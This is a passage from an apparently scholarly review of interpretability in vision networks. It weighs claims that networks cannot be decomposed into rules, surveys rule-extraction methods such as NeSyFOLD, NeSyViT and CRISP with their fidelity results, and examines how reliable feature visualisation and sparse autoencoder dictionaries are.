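Their example of an upside-down face has a similar problem. Merleau-Ponty describes how such a face becomes monstrous if someone looks at it for long enough. Beckmann and colleagues say, without reporting an experiment, that a network trained only on upright faces would fail on inverted ones, whereas a system that translated faces into symbols could have reversed the rotation at once. But a symbolic program can fail in the same way. The rule "if there are two eyes above a mouth, answer *face*" gives the wrong answer for every inverted face, so the program needs another rule to turn the picture round. A network can also learn about rotation if its training covers it. The same article describes RotNet, a network that learned to identify whether a photograph was rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and that relied heavily on faces to do so.

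The remaining argument is that nobody has yet succeeded in decomposing a network's activity. Beckmann and colleagues first say that nobody can clearly decompose it into symbolic operations "so far at least", and later that some processes "could, by nature, be non-decomposable". But by the end of the article they refer to "the fact that DL [deep learning] is non-decomposable". Failure so far doesn't establish this. Nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs in 1800, but they were deciphered in the 1820s. Beckmann and colleagues would need to give a reason why every future attempt must fail, such as a proof that any adequate description would be about as long as the list of weights, and they give none.

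A process can be opaque to the person who relies on it without being opaque to everyone. Some writers compare the opacity of neural networks with the opacity of habits, since people cannot say how they recognise a face. But people cannot inspect their own brains while they look, whereas researchers can read every weight in a network and repeat any experiment exactly, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

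Interpretability researchers also make an unproved assumption, that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture the principle of explanatory optimism. One reason to believe it is that a network that does well on new images has picked up some regularity in its training data, and regularities make shorter descriptions possible. But a shorter description may be no easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention zip files, which are smaller than the original files but generally don't help anyone understand them better.

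The published article is more moderate than its preprint, *Rejecting Cognitivism* (2023), which promised a framework without the cognitivist notion of representation. The later version aims only to do without the ideal of decomposability. It accepts that some units respond strongly to particular concepts, but adds that these units may have other roles. This position is easier to defend, but it also leaves more room for interpretability research.

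Beckmann and colleagues also admit that although a network's layers work in order, its processing lacks the time of lived perception, in which people keep adjusting what they see. This admission matters more for expectations. Their two networks for perception, RotNet and a face recogniser called DeepFace, work on still pictures. Whatever these networks show about recognising a face, they provide little evidence about waiting for a ball to come out from behind a screen.

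### When activity stands for something

An experiment can help to settle whether activity is a representation only for the engineer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three criteria, paraphrased from the philosopher Harding, for activity to represent a property:

- **Information.** The activity correlates with the property well enough for a probe to predict it. The measure is mutual information, written *I*(*h*(*x*); *Z*), where *h*(*x*) is the activity for input *x* and *Z* is the property. If half the inputs have the property and the activity always shows which ones, the mutual information is 1 bit. If activity and property are unrelated, it is 0.
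- **Use.** The network relies on this information, so removing it makes the network worse at its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activity can be wrong. If an experimenter copies the relevant activity from an input that has the property to one that lacks it, the network becomes more likely to treat the second input as having the property.

The recurrent unit described earlier kept an activity of 1.5 after a slow ball and 3 after a fast one. A probe can easily tell the balls apart from this activity, so the unit carries information about speed. Suppose the network predicts the rest of the film, and its predictions get worse when an experimenter gives the unit the same activity for both balls. Then the network uses that information. The experimenter can also replace the 1.5 with a 3. If the network then predicts that the slow ball will come out after one second instead of two, as it would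 for a fast ball, the rest of the network uses the 3 as a sign of speed, regardless of how an engineer labels the unit.

Some accounts require that a representation be capable of error, because information, in one common usage, is always true. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both convey information, but it seems natural to say that only the thermometer has the function of representing temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), however, notes that some notions of carrying information may allow for error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the requirement, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. It also objects to tying a representation to one task, because this makes explanations less general.

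It is hard to show that a network uses a particular property. If every dog in the training photographs stands on grass, an attempt to remove "dog" from the network's activity might also remove "grass", and either loss could explain why the network then performs worse. Williams and colleagues report that Harding makes a similar objection to iterative null space projection, the technique amnesic probing uses to remove a property. She argues that it cannot distinguish the property a researcher has in mind from others that occur alongside it.

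The criteria also leave some doubt about what the activity represents. Suppose a unit responds to dogs and, at dusk, to foxes. It might represent "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or represent "dog or fox at dusk" and always be right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it closely resembles the question of what counts as the same type. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that what a state represents depends partly on the parts of the system that use it. If later layers use the unit only to produce the label "dog", that favours treating its response to foxes as an error, though it does not rule out every odd alternative.

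Even if activity meets all three criteria, rules may not describe how the network gets from one representation to the next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match too. Two programs can reproduce the "at least two" unit:

- Program A adds up the inputs and answers 1 if the total is 2 or more.
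- Program B checks the first and second inputs, then the first and third, then the second and third, and answers 1 if both inputs in any pair are on.

Both programs are right for all eight patterns, but only program A computes the total that the unit computes, so only it is a faithful explanation of the unit. The causal criteria can therefore refute the claim that representations exist only for engineers, but they can't show that a network can be broken down into rules.

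### Beckmann's later work

Two years after the article on phenomenology, Beckmann took a much more favourable view of interpretability. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that language models form features that work somewhat like human concepts. At a higher level, they say, models connect features to represent facts, and sometimes models stop relying on memorised facts and learn a compact circuit that connects those facts.

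One of Beckmann and Queloz's examples is a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Its strongest responses occur only when that bridge is present, which suggests that it does not just detect bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers fixed the feature's activity at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model uses the feature to produce its output. The experiment shows that the feature can drive the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary conversations, where its activity never gets that high.

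Beckmann and Queloz also discuss an answer to the worry that symbols need somebody to assign their meaning. On one theory, a state has the function of representing something because it was selected for certain effects. Training selects among a network's possible states in a similar way, so a state could acquire such a function, and could therefore misrepresent something, without a programmer deciding what it means.

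A phenomenon called grokking has been used to argue that rules might still be found in a network that learned without them. For a long time, a network may seem only to memorise its training examples. Then it abruptly starts to get new cases right, and its internal complexity typically falls. It appears to replace a large collection of cases with something more compact, even though nobody has given it a rule.

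This is at most a partial decomposition. Beckmann and Queloz stress that the same model contains compact mechanisms, memorised fragments and shallow rules of thumb. Their evidence also comes mainly from language models, so someone could accept it and still doubt that perception works the same way. But the evidence is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that features might be representations only for the scientist.

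### Rules that are nearly right

Paul Smolensky proposed a middle position in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). In his view, patterns of activity across many units can stand for things people have concepts for, though single units usually do not. An exact account of the network has to describe the units and their weights. Symbolic rules about the patterns are only approximately true, much as Newton's laws approximate the more exact account that quantum mechanics gives of a falling stone.

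A higher-level description of a system can be correct without applying to each part. For example, a pocket calculator adds 37 and 5 even though none of its transistors stands for 37. The same may be true of a neural network, although Beckmann and colleagues find it unclear how one could carry out symbolic operations at a higher level without any symbol-like operations inside.

A small change to the three-input unit shows how a rule could be approximately true. If the weights are 1.1, 1.0 and 0.6 and the threshold is 1.65, the rule "at least two inputs are on" now gives the right answer for seven of the eight patterns, a fidelity of 87.5%. It fails for 0 1 1, where the total is 1.6, just below the threshold. Adding "except when only the second and third are on" makes the rule exact again.

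With three inputs, the rule needs only one exception. A photograph has thousands of pixels, and a rule about it might need more exceptions than anyone could read, or a few rules might cover nearly every case. We can't tell which from the fact that the network learned without rules. To find out, someone has to extract the rules, count them and measure how often they agree with the network.

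## How are logical rules extracted from an image classifier, and how faithful are they?

Researchers have extracted rules from trained neural networks since the early 1990s. Some methods use the network's weights or the activity of its units to write rules for its parts. Others treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its outputs for many inputs. In *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) trace this division to a 1995 survey, which also allowed for combinations of the two.

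### Two early methods

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik's M-of-N method of 1993 looks inside. It turns a unit's weights into a rule of the form "at least M of these N inputs are on". Take a unit with four inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if their weighted total reaches 3.5:

```
weights                                  2.1   2.0   1.9   0.1
group similar weights and average them   2.0   2.0   2.0   0.1
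drop groups that can't change the answer 2.0   2.0   2.0    -
```

The fourth input can't change the answer. If only one of the first three inputs is on, the original total is at most 2.2, and if two are on, it is at least 3.9. The rule "at least two of the first three inputs are on" therefore agrees with the original unit on all 16 patterns. But averaging can introduce errors. If the threshold were 3.95, the rule would be wrong for the pattern 0 1 1 0, where the total is 3.9.

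The method works best when weights fall into clear groups and each input has a known meaning. Towell and Shavlik usually had both, because they built their networks from human-written rules and then used training to correct those rules. An ordinary image network, however, starts from random weights, and most of its units receive graded inputs.

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik described in 1996, uses only the network's outputs to build a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a class. At each step, it expands the branch where it estimates that expansion could most improve the tree's agreement with the network. The estimate is the share of inputs that reach the branch multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. A branch that receives 40% of inputs and disagrees with the network on a quarter of them scores 0.10, so TREPAN expands it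 before a branch that receives 10% and disagrees on half of them, which scores 0.05. If too few training examples reach a branch, TREPAN generates new ones and uses the network to classify them.

TREPAN works on any classifier, but its questions are about the inputs, which for an image network are pixels. A dog can be anywhere in a photograph, so a question about particular pixels reveals little. More recent methods for images therefore keep most of the network and use rules only for its last steps.

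### From filters to a logic program

NeSyFOLD works on convolutional networks and writes rules about their filters, the sets of weights that they apply across the whole picture. The method has four steps:

1. **Measure.** For every training image, each filter in the last convolutional layer produces a grid of responses. NeSyFOLD squares these, adds them up and takes the square root, which leaves one number per filter.
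2. **Switch.** A filter counts as on if its number exceeds a threshold, which is 0.6 times its average over the training images plus 0.7 times its standard deviation. An average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 give a threshold of 3.8.
3. **Learn rules.** A program called FOLD-SE-M receives a table with a row for each image and a column for each filter. It looks for conditions that cover many images of one class and few of any other, and then for exceptions to them. The standard example of such a rule is that a bird flies unless it is a penguin.
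4. **Name the filters.** For each filter in the rules, NeSyFOLD takes the ten images that excite it most and checks which objects occupy the region where it responds. People have already marked the objects in these images. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, the filter's name might be "cabinets1 door1".

One resulting rule might classify an image as a bathroom if the bathtub filter is on and the bed filter is off, unless some exception applies. The rules replace everything above the convolutional layers. A new image still passes through those layers, and the first rule whose conditions hold gives the class.

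Padalkar and colleagues tested this on VGG16, a convolutional network, using photographs of rooms, roads and German traffic signs. The table below shows some of their results. The last column gives the total number of conditions across all the rules.

| Classes | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97% | 92% | 93% | 28 |
| 3 rooms | 94% | 84% | 85% | 49 |
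| 5 rooms | 85% | 64% | 67% | 131 |
| 10 rooms and offices | 70% | 42% | 46% | 131 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 75% | 418 |

The rules approximate the top of the network fairly well when there are two types of room, but with ten they disagree with it on more than half of the images, so they can hardly explain its answers. The ten-room case was also the hardest for the network, and Padalkar and colleagues learned the rules only from the tenth of the images on which the network was most confident.

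To make the networks easier to describe, they then retrained them with Elite BackProp, which makes each class depend on only a few filters. Averaged over seven sets of classes, the number of conditions fell from 120 to 36, while fidelity rose from 78% to 80%. But these shorter rules describe the retrained networks rather than the originals. A variant in *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) starts by grouping filters that respond in similar ways, instead of treating each one separately.

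### What a threshold throws away

Padalkar and colleagues attribute much of the decline to the second step, in which graded responses become on or off. Suppose that a network has one filter for beds and one for sinks, each with a threshold of 3.8, and that it answers "bedroom" if the bed filter responds more strongly and "bathroom" otherwise:

```
            bed   sink   network's answer   what the rules receive
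photo 1      9     5         bedroom              on, on
photo 2      5     9         bathroom             on, on
```

The rules receive the same input for both photographs. No rule over these two symbols, however long, can match the network on both.

The first step also discards information about position, because it adds up the squares of a filter's responses across the whole picture. A filter that responds with 3 and 4 gets a 5 whether those responses are at the top of the picture or the bottom. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives the example of a rule that an image shows a bedroom if the network detects a bed and a pillow but no sink. Such a rule can't require the pillow to be on the bed, although the layers it replaces could have used that information.

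### Training a network to give yes-or-no answers

One way to lose less is to train the network so that its activity is already nearly on or off. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, did this with a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. A final layer normally turns the transformer's summary of the image into a score for each class. In their system, NeSyViT, they replaced that layer with 128 units whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. They trained the network so that images of the same class give similar patterns, outputs stay close to 0 or 1, and few units are on at once, an idea that comes from sparse autoencoders. FOLD-SE-M then learned the rules as before.

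| Classes | Unmodified transformer | NeSyViT | Rules | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 99% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 rooms | 98% | 99% | 3 | 3 |
| 5 rooms | 90% | 98% | 5 | 5 |
| 10 rooms and offices | 76% | 94% | 10 | 14 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 98% | 43 | 51 |

These rules are much shorter than NeSyFOLD's, and on average the system is more accurate than the unmodified transformer. The rules may not be the reason, however, because the unmodified transformer also lacked the new layer and the training that went with it, and that training may have produced most of the gain.

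Padalkar and Gupta do not report fidelity, but on the ten rooms and offices, the rules can't be very faithful to the unmodified transformer. The rules are right on 94% of images and the transformer on 76%, so they must disagree on at least 18% of images, which makes fidelity at most 82%.

There are also almost exactly as many rules as classes. The training encourages each unit to switch on mainly for images of one class, so the layers below have probably done most of the sorting before the rules apply. This is why a rule can be as short as "if this unit is on, answer *bedroom*".

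For three rooms, the whole program is:

- If the unit labelled "bed" is on, answer *bedroom*.
- Otherwise, if the unit labelled "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range" is off, answer *bathroom*.
- Otherwise, if the unit labelled "refrigerator" is on, answer *kitchen*.

This program classifies 99% of test images correctly. It would also classify an image of a beach as a bathroom if neither of the first two units responded to it. The second rule works only because the designers decided in advance that every image shows one of three rooms, which makes the task a micro-world in Dreyfus's sense.

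### What the symbols stand for

The names in such rules can be wrong. Of the three units above, only the one labelled "bed" responded clearly to the object it is named after. The other two responded to mixtures, and Padalkar and Gupta warn that some labels mislead. The check on labels in the NeSyFOLD experiments was also lenient. It counted a label as correct if any object it named was visible, which favours long labels. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) notes more generally that systems combining a network with logic can be very accurate even when their symbols encode unrelated concepts. If training rewards only the right class, a unit for bedside lamps may work as well as a unit for beds.

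Obscuring part of the picture is a better check. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with a thousand classes. For each image, they ranked the units that feed the final layer by how much they contribute to the network's answer, then added units in that order until the selected units alone gave the same answer as the full network. They turned each selected unit into an on-or-off symbol and blurred parts of the image until the symbol switched off. If blurring a squirrel's tail switches a symbol off, that is evidence that its unit was responding to the tail. They acknowledge that blurring can also disturb a network simply because blurred images are unusual.

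Few units were needed, typically one in the network ResNet-50 and seven in the network Swin-T. But one ResNet unit responded to both foxes' ears and the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular. Naming it "fox ear" or "church top" would be inaccurate, and a rule that used either name would seem clearer than it is.

VisionLogic's developers tested how well people could predict a network's answers on new images after seeing explanations. They did not measure fidelity, because VisionLogic's symbols do not classify images by themselves. The study included 465 participants who passed the screening. For a network that distinguishes huskies from wolves, VisionLogic's explanations made people 25% more accurate than no explanation did. For kit foxes and red foxes, people did slightly better without an explanation.

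### Rules that reach down to the pixels

Even a rule with correctly labelled symbols leaves most of the network unexplained. If it mentions a bed, for example, it doesn't explain how the layers below detect one. In *CRISP*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tried to replace those layers with rules about pixels. They treated each of the 256 units in their networks' last hidden layer as on or off, and trained a separate rule learner, called a Tsetlin machine, for each unit. Each machine has 50 clauses that vote on whether its unit should be on, which makes 12,800 clauses for the layer. A clause might require one pixel to be brighter than a certain level and another to be darker.

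On new images, the rules matched the units between 68% and 86% of the time, depending on the network and the data. This is less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing each unit's more common state would have matched it about 61% to 74% of the time. Chan and colleagues then gave the predicted units to the network's own final layer and measured how often it still chose the right class:

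| Images | Original network | With units predicted by rules |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.0% | 84.7% |
| Clothing | 87.8% | 78.4% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | 96.9% | 58.8% |

Reducing each unit to on or off did not change this network's output, because its final layer uses only the sign of each unit's activity. All of the loss therefore came from the rules about pixels. On the digits, these rules gave the correct state for 84% of the units, so about 40 of the 256 were wrong for an average image.

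Describing the pixels more coarsely, with one threshold for each brightness value, raised fidelity to up to 87.5% on photographs of house numbers and 92.1% on small colour photographs of objects. Chan and colleagues did not test the final layer on those two sets and trained each version only once, so it is unclear how much of the networks' accuracy these better rules would preserve.

A bright pixel is easy to understand, but 12,800 clauses about bright pixels are not much easier to understand than the weights. NeSyFOLD's rules have the opposite problem. They are short enough to read, but only because they use symbols such as "bed" that still need explaining. A set of rules that describes the whole network would need intermediate symbols, such as edges, legs and pillows, and rules that connect them.

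*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) avoids the problem by having experts write the rules. A statistical model then selects the rule that best fits the concepts and the label a network predicts for an image. The method assumes that every image satisfies exactly one of the experts' rules. The explanations are readable by design, but a good fit does not show that the network uses the rule to compute its answer.

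### Fidelity, accuracy and length

Zhi-Hua Zhou argued in 2004 that the fidelity of extracted rules to a network can conflict with their accuracy. If a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, rules that copy it perfectly are also right on 90, while rules that are right on all 100 agree with the network on only 90. The first set is needed to understand how the network works, because it reproduces the network's mistakes. The second is needed if the goal is an accurate classifier that people can read. NeSyViT's results on ten rooms are therefore encouraging for building a readable classifier but of little use for understanding the original transformer.

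Padalkar and colleagues cite experiments in which people found larger sets of rules harder to interpret, but shortening a rule by dropping its exceptions usually makes it less faithful. Long rules are not necessarily faithful, however. In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) compared four extraction methods on small networks trained on simpler data than images. On one data set, an older method needed 392 clauses to reach a fidelity of 87.4%, a newer one reached 91.5% with about seven, and their own reached 90.8% with six. Much of the length of the older method's rules therefore came from the method and not from the network.

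The length of a rule also depends on the form it is written in. "At least 10 of these 20 inputs are on" is a single M-of-N rule. Writing it as a list of alternatives, each naming the inputs that must be on, takes 184,756 alternatives, one for each way of choosing 10 inputs from 20. A researcher who allowed only such lists might conclude that a very simple unit had no short description.

Even if a short exact rule exists, finding it or checking it may take too long. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking whether a property holds for every input is NP-complete for networks whose units turn negative totals into zero. Every known method for such problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. In 2020, Pablo Barceló and colleagues studied the search for the smallest set of input values that settles a network's answer regardless of the other values. This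 search is easy for a single threshold unit, but probably even harder than an NP-complete problem for networks with several layers.

These results describe the worst case, and trained networks may be more regular. They also concern exact answers, whereas a rule that is right on 95% of photographs can be checked by testing it on a sample. Finally, they limit how quickly a rule can be found but leave open whether one exists, so they do not provide the proof that Beckmann and colleagues would need to call networks non-decomposable by nature.

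### Rules about labels and rules about expectations

Decoding is the easiest of the four tests for these methods to pass, although a symbol that carries information about beds may also respond to other things. VisionLogic provides some evidence of use, because the selected units preserve the network's answer when all the others feeding the final layer are set to zero. NeSyFOLD's rules do not pass the circuit test. FOLD-SE-M learns them from a table of which filters are on, without using the weights of the layers they replace, so they may reach the same answers through a different computation. M-of-N uses the weights, but the example above covers only one unit. NeSyFOLD comes close to passing the replacement test for the top of a network that distinguishes two rooms, but does much worse with ten. CRISP replaces far more of the network and loses 9 to 38 percentage points of accuracy.

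These rules all end in a label, or in the state of a unit that helps to choose one, and none predicts what will happen next. Logical rules can express predictions, for example that if a ball was moving fast when it went behind a screen, it will come out within a second. FOLD-SE-M could learn such a rule if somebody listed the possible outcomes in advance and gave it symbols for speed, but networks that classify single photographs have no information about speed. Automata extracted from recurrent networks come closer to making predictions, since an automaton specifies which state follows which.

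These rules leave out some of what people expect to see, even in a still picture. Someone who opens a bathroom door expects to find a bath, a shower or at least a basin. NeSyViT's rule for bathrooms requires only that kitchen equipment be absent, so an empty room could satisfy it.

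## Are the features that interpretability tools find the network's own?

The rules for rooms relied on symbols for single filters or units, and superposition makes many of those hard to name. Researchers have therefore turned from single units to directions in the network's activation space, which they find with sparse autoencoders. But an autoencoder's design affects which directions it finds, so some may reflect the autoencoder more than the network.

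### Names and pictures for single units

David Bau and colleagues introduced Network Dissection in 2017 to name units automatically. According to *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), it scores every unit in a convolutional network against pictures in which people have marked concepts pixel by pixel. Suppose a unit responds in a region of 100 pixels, a lamp covers 80 pixels, and 60 pixels belong to both. Together the two regions cover 120 pixels, so the overlap score is 60/120, or 0.5. A unit whose overlap score for lamps is high enough across many pictures counts as a lamp detector. The method can find only concepts that somebody has marked.

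Feature visualisation needs no list of concepts. A computer starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise a unit's response, until the image excites the unit strongly. For a wheel detector, the result might be a picture crowded with wheel-like shapes.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether example images help people predict what a unit will do. Participants saw nine images that excited a unit strongly and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. The example images were either photographs or synthetic visualisations. The experiment covered 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

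People answered correctly about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, while guessing would give 50%. Synthetic images helped less in every network. Newer networks were no easier to understand. The largest, ConvNeXt-B, has about 13 times as many weights as GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), but people did slightly worse on it.

Even the 80% came from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs were among those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs. Scores fell sharply with natural examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones. A name based on the images that activate a unit most is therefore a poor guide to how the unit responds to most images.

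### Pictures that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's builder can make feature visualisations show almost anything. In one example, they took two units in InceptionV1, one that responds to feathers and one that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, and a new unit that copies the feather unit for photographs and the doughnut unit for synthetic images. A visualisation of the new unit shows a doughnut, although the unit responds to feathers in photographs.

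When they did this to the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

Ordinary networks contain no such traps, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. If a visualisation of "cat" shows how the network processes cats, it should excite many of the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, a class's visualisation and photographs of that class produced activity about as different as photographs of two different classes did. The similarity increased only in the last third.

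They also proved that, without further knowledge of a unit, nobody can rely on its highest and lowest responses to predict the others. Suppose two units each take a number from 0 to 1 as input. One outputs the number itself. The other outputs 0 for inputs up to 0.95 and then rises in a straight line to 1. Both output 0 for an input of 0 and 1 for an input of 1, but for an input of 0.9 the first outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0. A particular visualisation may still be a good guide, because the proof only rules out a guarantee. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these images to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it.

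### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the activity of the original network into a list of strengths, and a decoder, which uses the strengths to rebuild the activity. Training tries to make a loss as small as possible:

```
encoder:   z  = g(W x + b)
decoder:   x' = D z + c
loss:      |x - x'|²  +  λ (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)
```

Here x is the original activity, z is the list of strengths, and x' is the rebuilt activity. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary. W holds the encoder's weights, b and c are biases, and g turns negative numbers into zero. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength, scaled by λ. Training changes only the autoencoder, not the original network.

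Suppose that the original network has two units with activity (3.1, 4), and that the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Here are two ways to write the activity:

```
              strength of each direction        rebuilt       squared   total
            (1, 0)   (0, 1)   (0.6, 0.8)        activity       error    strength
version 1    3.1       4          0            (3.1, 4)          0        7.1
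version 2     0        0         5.06          (3.04, 4.05)    0.006      5.06
```

With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.71 for the first version and 0.51 for the second. The autoencoder therefore gets a lower loss with one direction and a small error than with two directions and no error. If λ were 0, the first version would have the lower loss.

Other designs limit the number of directions more directly. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero.

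The example also shows how the tool could introduce a feature. The network might compute "striped" along the first direction and "round" along the second, without ever combining the two properties. If its training images include many striped balls, an autoencoder can still lower its loss by learning a direction for striped balls, because the loss favours short descriptions of the activity, whether or not they match the steps in the network's computation.

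### What the dictionaries contain

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images. DINOv2 represents each patch of an image with 768 numbers. The autoencoder learned a dictionary of 32,000 directions, of which about eight could be active per patch, and reproduced more than 88% of the variation in DINOv2's activity.

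To find out which features matter for which tasks, Fel and colleagues examined simple linear models that use DINOv2's activity to classify images, outline objects or estimate depth. For outlining, the 50 most important features all responded along the borders of objects. For depth, they altered the images, for example by blurring away shadows, and found three main groups of features. One responded to perspective lines, another to shadows and the third to changes in fine texture.

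The oddest features appeared in classification. For rabbits, one of the most important features responded to every part of the picture except the rabbit, but it stopped responding when the rabbit was removed. Fel and colleagues call such features "Elsewhere" concepts. A heat map of this feature would make the classifier seem to rely on the grass around the rabbit, but the feature depends on the rabbit being there.

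*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) found a similar problem in another vision transformer, CLIP-ViT. A feature is often strongest at patches that don't cause it to respond, because the network mixes information from the whole image. One feature seemed to detect an open mouth but turned out to depend on eyes and a nose as well.

These experiments show what the features depend on and that they can be decoded from DINOv2. They don't yet show that DINOv2 uses the features, because the three tasks are performed by linear models that researchers trained on top of it.

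The variation that the dictionary fails to reproduce, up to 12%, may also matter. In the small example, the rebuilt activity was almost perfect, but a later unit with weights 10 and −10 and a bias of 9.5 would output 0.5 for the original activity and 0 for the rebuilt activity. The rebuilt activity can therefore lose a difference that the network depends on, even when the average error is small.

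DINOv2 is also trained to predict a description of hidden patches, so its activity might contain expectations about what is out of view. The "Elsewhere" feature comes close to what Husserl called an outer horizon, since the activity for a patch of grass carries information about the rabbit beside it. But the feature is not evidence of expectations about anything unseen, because the rabbit is in the picture and the feature disappears without it.

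### A second run gives a different dictionary

If a dictionary lists the network's own features, training the autoencoder again should give roughly the same list. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained several autoencoder designs on DINOv2 four times each, changing only the random start. They paired the directions from different runs as closely as possible and measured the cosine of the angle between the two directions in each pair. The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

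| Design | Variation reproduced | Average cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on strengths | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| Relaxed archetypal | 89.3% | 0.93 |

An average score of about 0.5 could mean that half of the features survived and half are new, which is how Fel and colleagues interpret it as a first approximation, or that every direction turned by nearly 60 degrees. The average alone can't distinguish between these. Either way, two TopK dictionaries can reproduce the activity equally well but break it into different features.

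The archetypal design is meant to make the features more stable by making each direction a weighted average of typical activities from the original network. The relaxed version allows small deviations from that average. Greater stability does not show that the design finds the right features, since a method that returned the same arbitrary list every time would score 1 for stability.

Comparing the dictionaries with the networks' own weights gives better evidence. The last layer of an image classifier has a set of weights for each class, and these define directions that the network certainly uses. Fel and colleagues looked for the dictionary direction closest to each class's direction. With 32,000 directions in the dictionary, the average match in a ResNet was 0.31 for TopK and 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal design, where 1 would be perfect. In a ConvNeXt, the scores were 0.17 and 0.56.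 The archetypal dictionaries came closer to the class directions but still matched them only partly.

Language models show the same instability. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 directions on part of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features recurred with a different random start. They conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features a model uses. Stability also depends on the sparsity setting the researcher chooses. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable at a setting of 64, about 56% at 128 and almost none at 256.

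Such percentages depend on what counts as the same feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, counts two directions as a match if their cosine is above 0.7, so they can be up to about 45 degrees apart. A stricter threshold would give a lower percentage.

### Each design assumes a geometry

Some disagreements between dictionaries come from their design rather than from chance. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that each design can isolate only features arranged in a certain way in the space of activity. The standard encoder and JumpReLU both draw a straight boundary between activity that switches a feature on and activity that leaves it off. In one dimension, such as brightness, this boundary is a threshold. It can separate either the bright patches or the dark patches from the rest, but it can't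 isolate the medium ones.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points, some of which no straight boundary could isolate. They gave a feature a score of 1 if it was on for every point in a cluster and no others. The standard encoder and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a straight boundary could isolate, but at most 0.5 on one that no straight boundary could.

TopK has a different limitation, which is that it uses the same number of directions for every input, although some properties take more numbers to describe than others. In another test, different clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK could reproduce 80% of the variation within a cluster only if k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

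Hindupur and colleagues then built SpaDE, which measures how close the activity is to a set of learned landmarks. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. When they applied it to DINOv2's activity for photographs of ten classes, its best features matched four of the classes perfectly, including gas pumps and French horns. SpaDE is therefore good at finding classes that people have named, but DINOv2 learned without those labels, so the match does not show that DINOv2 sorts images into the same groups. SpaDE also assumes that distance separates concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that it is the best design for every purpose.

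### Curves cut into pieces

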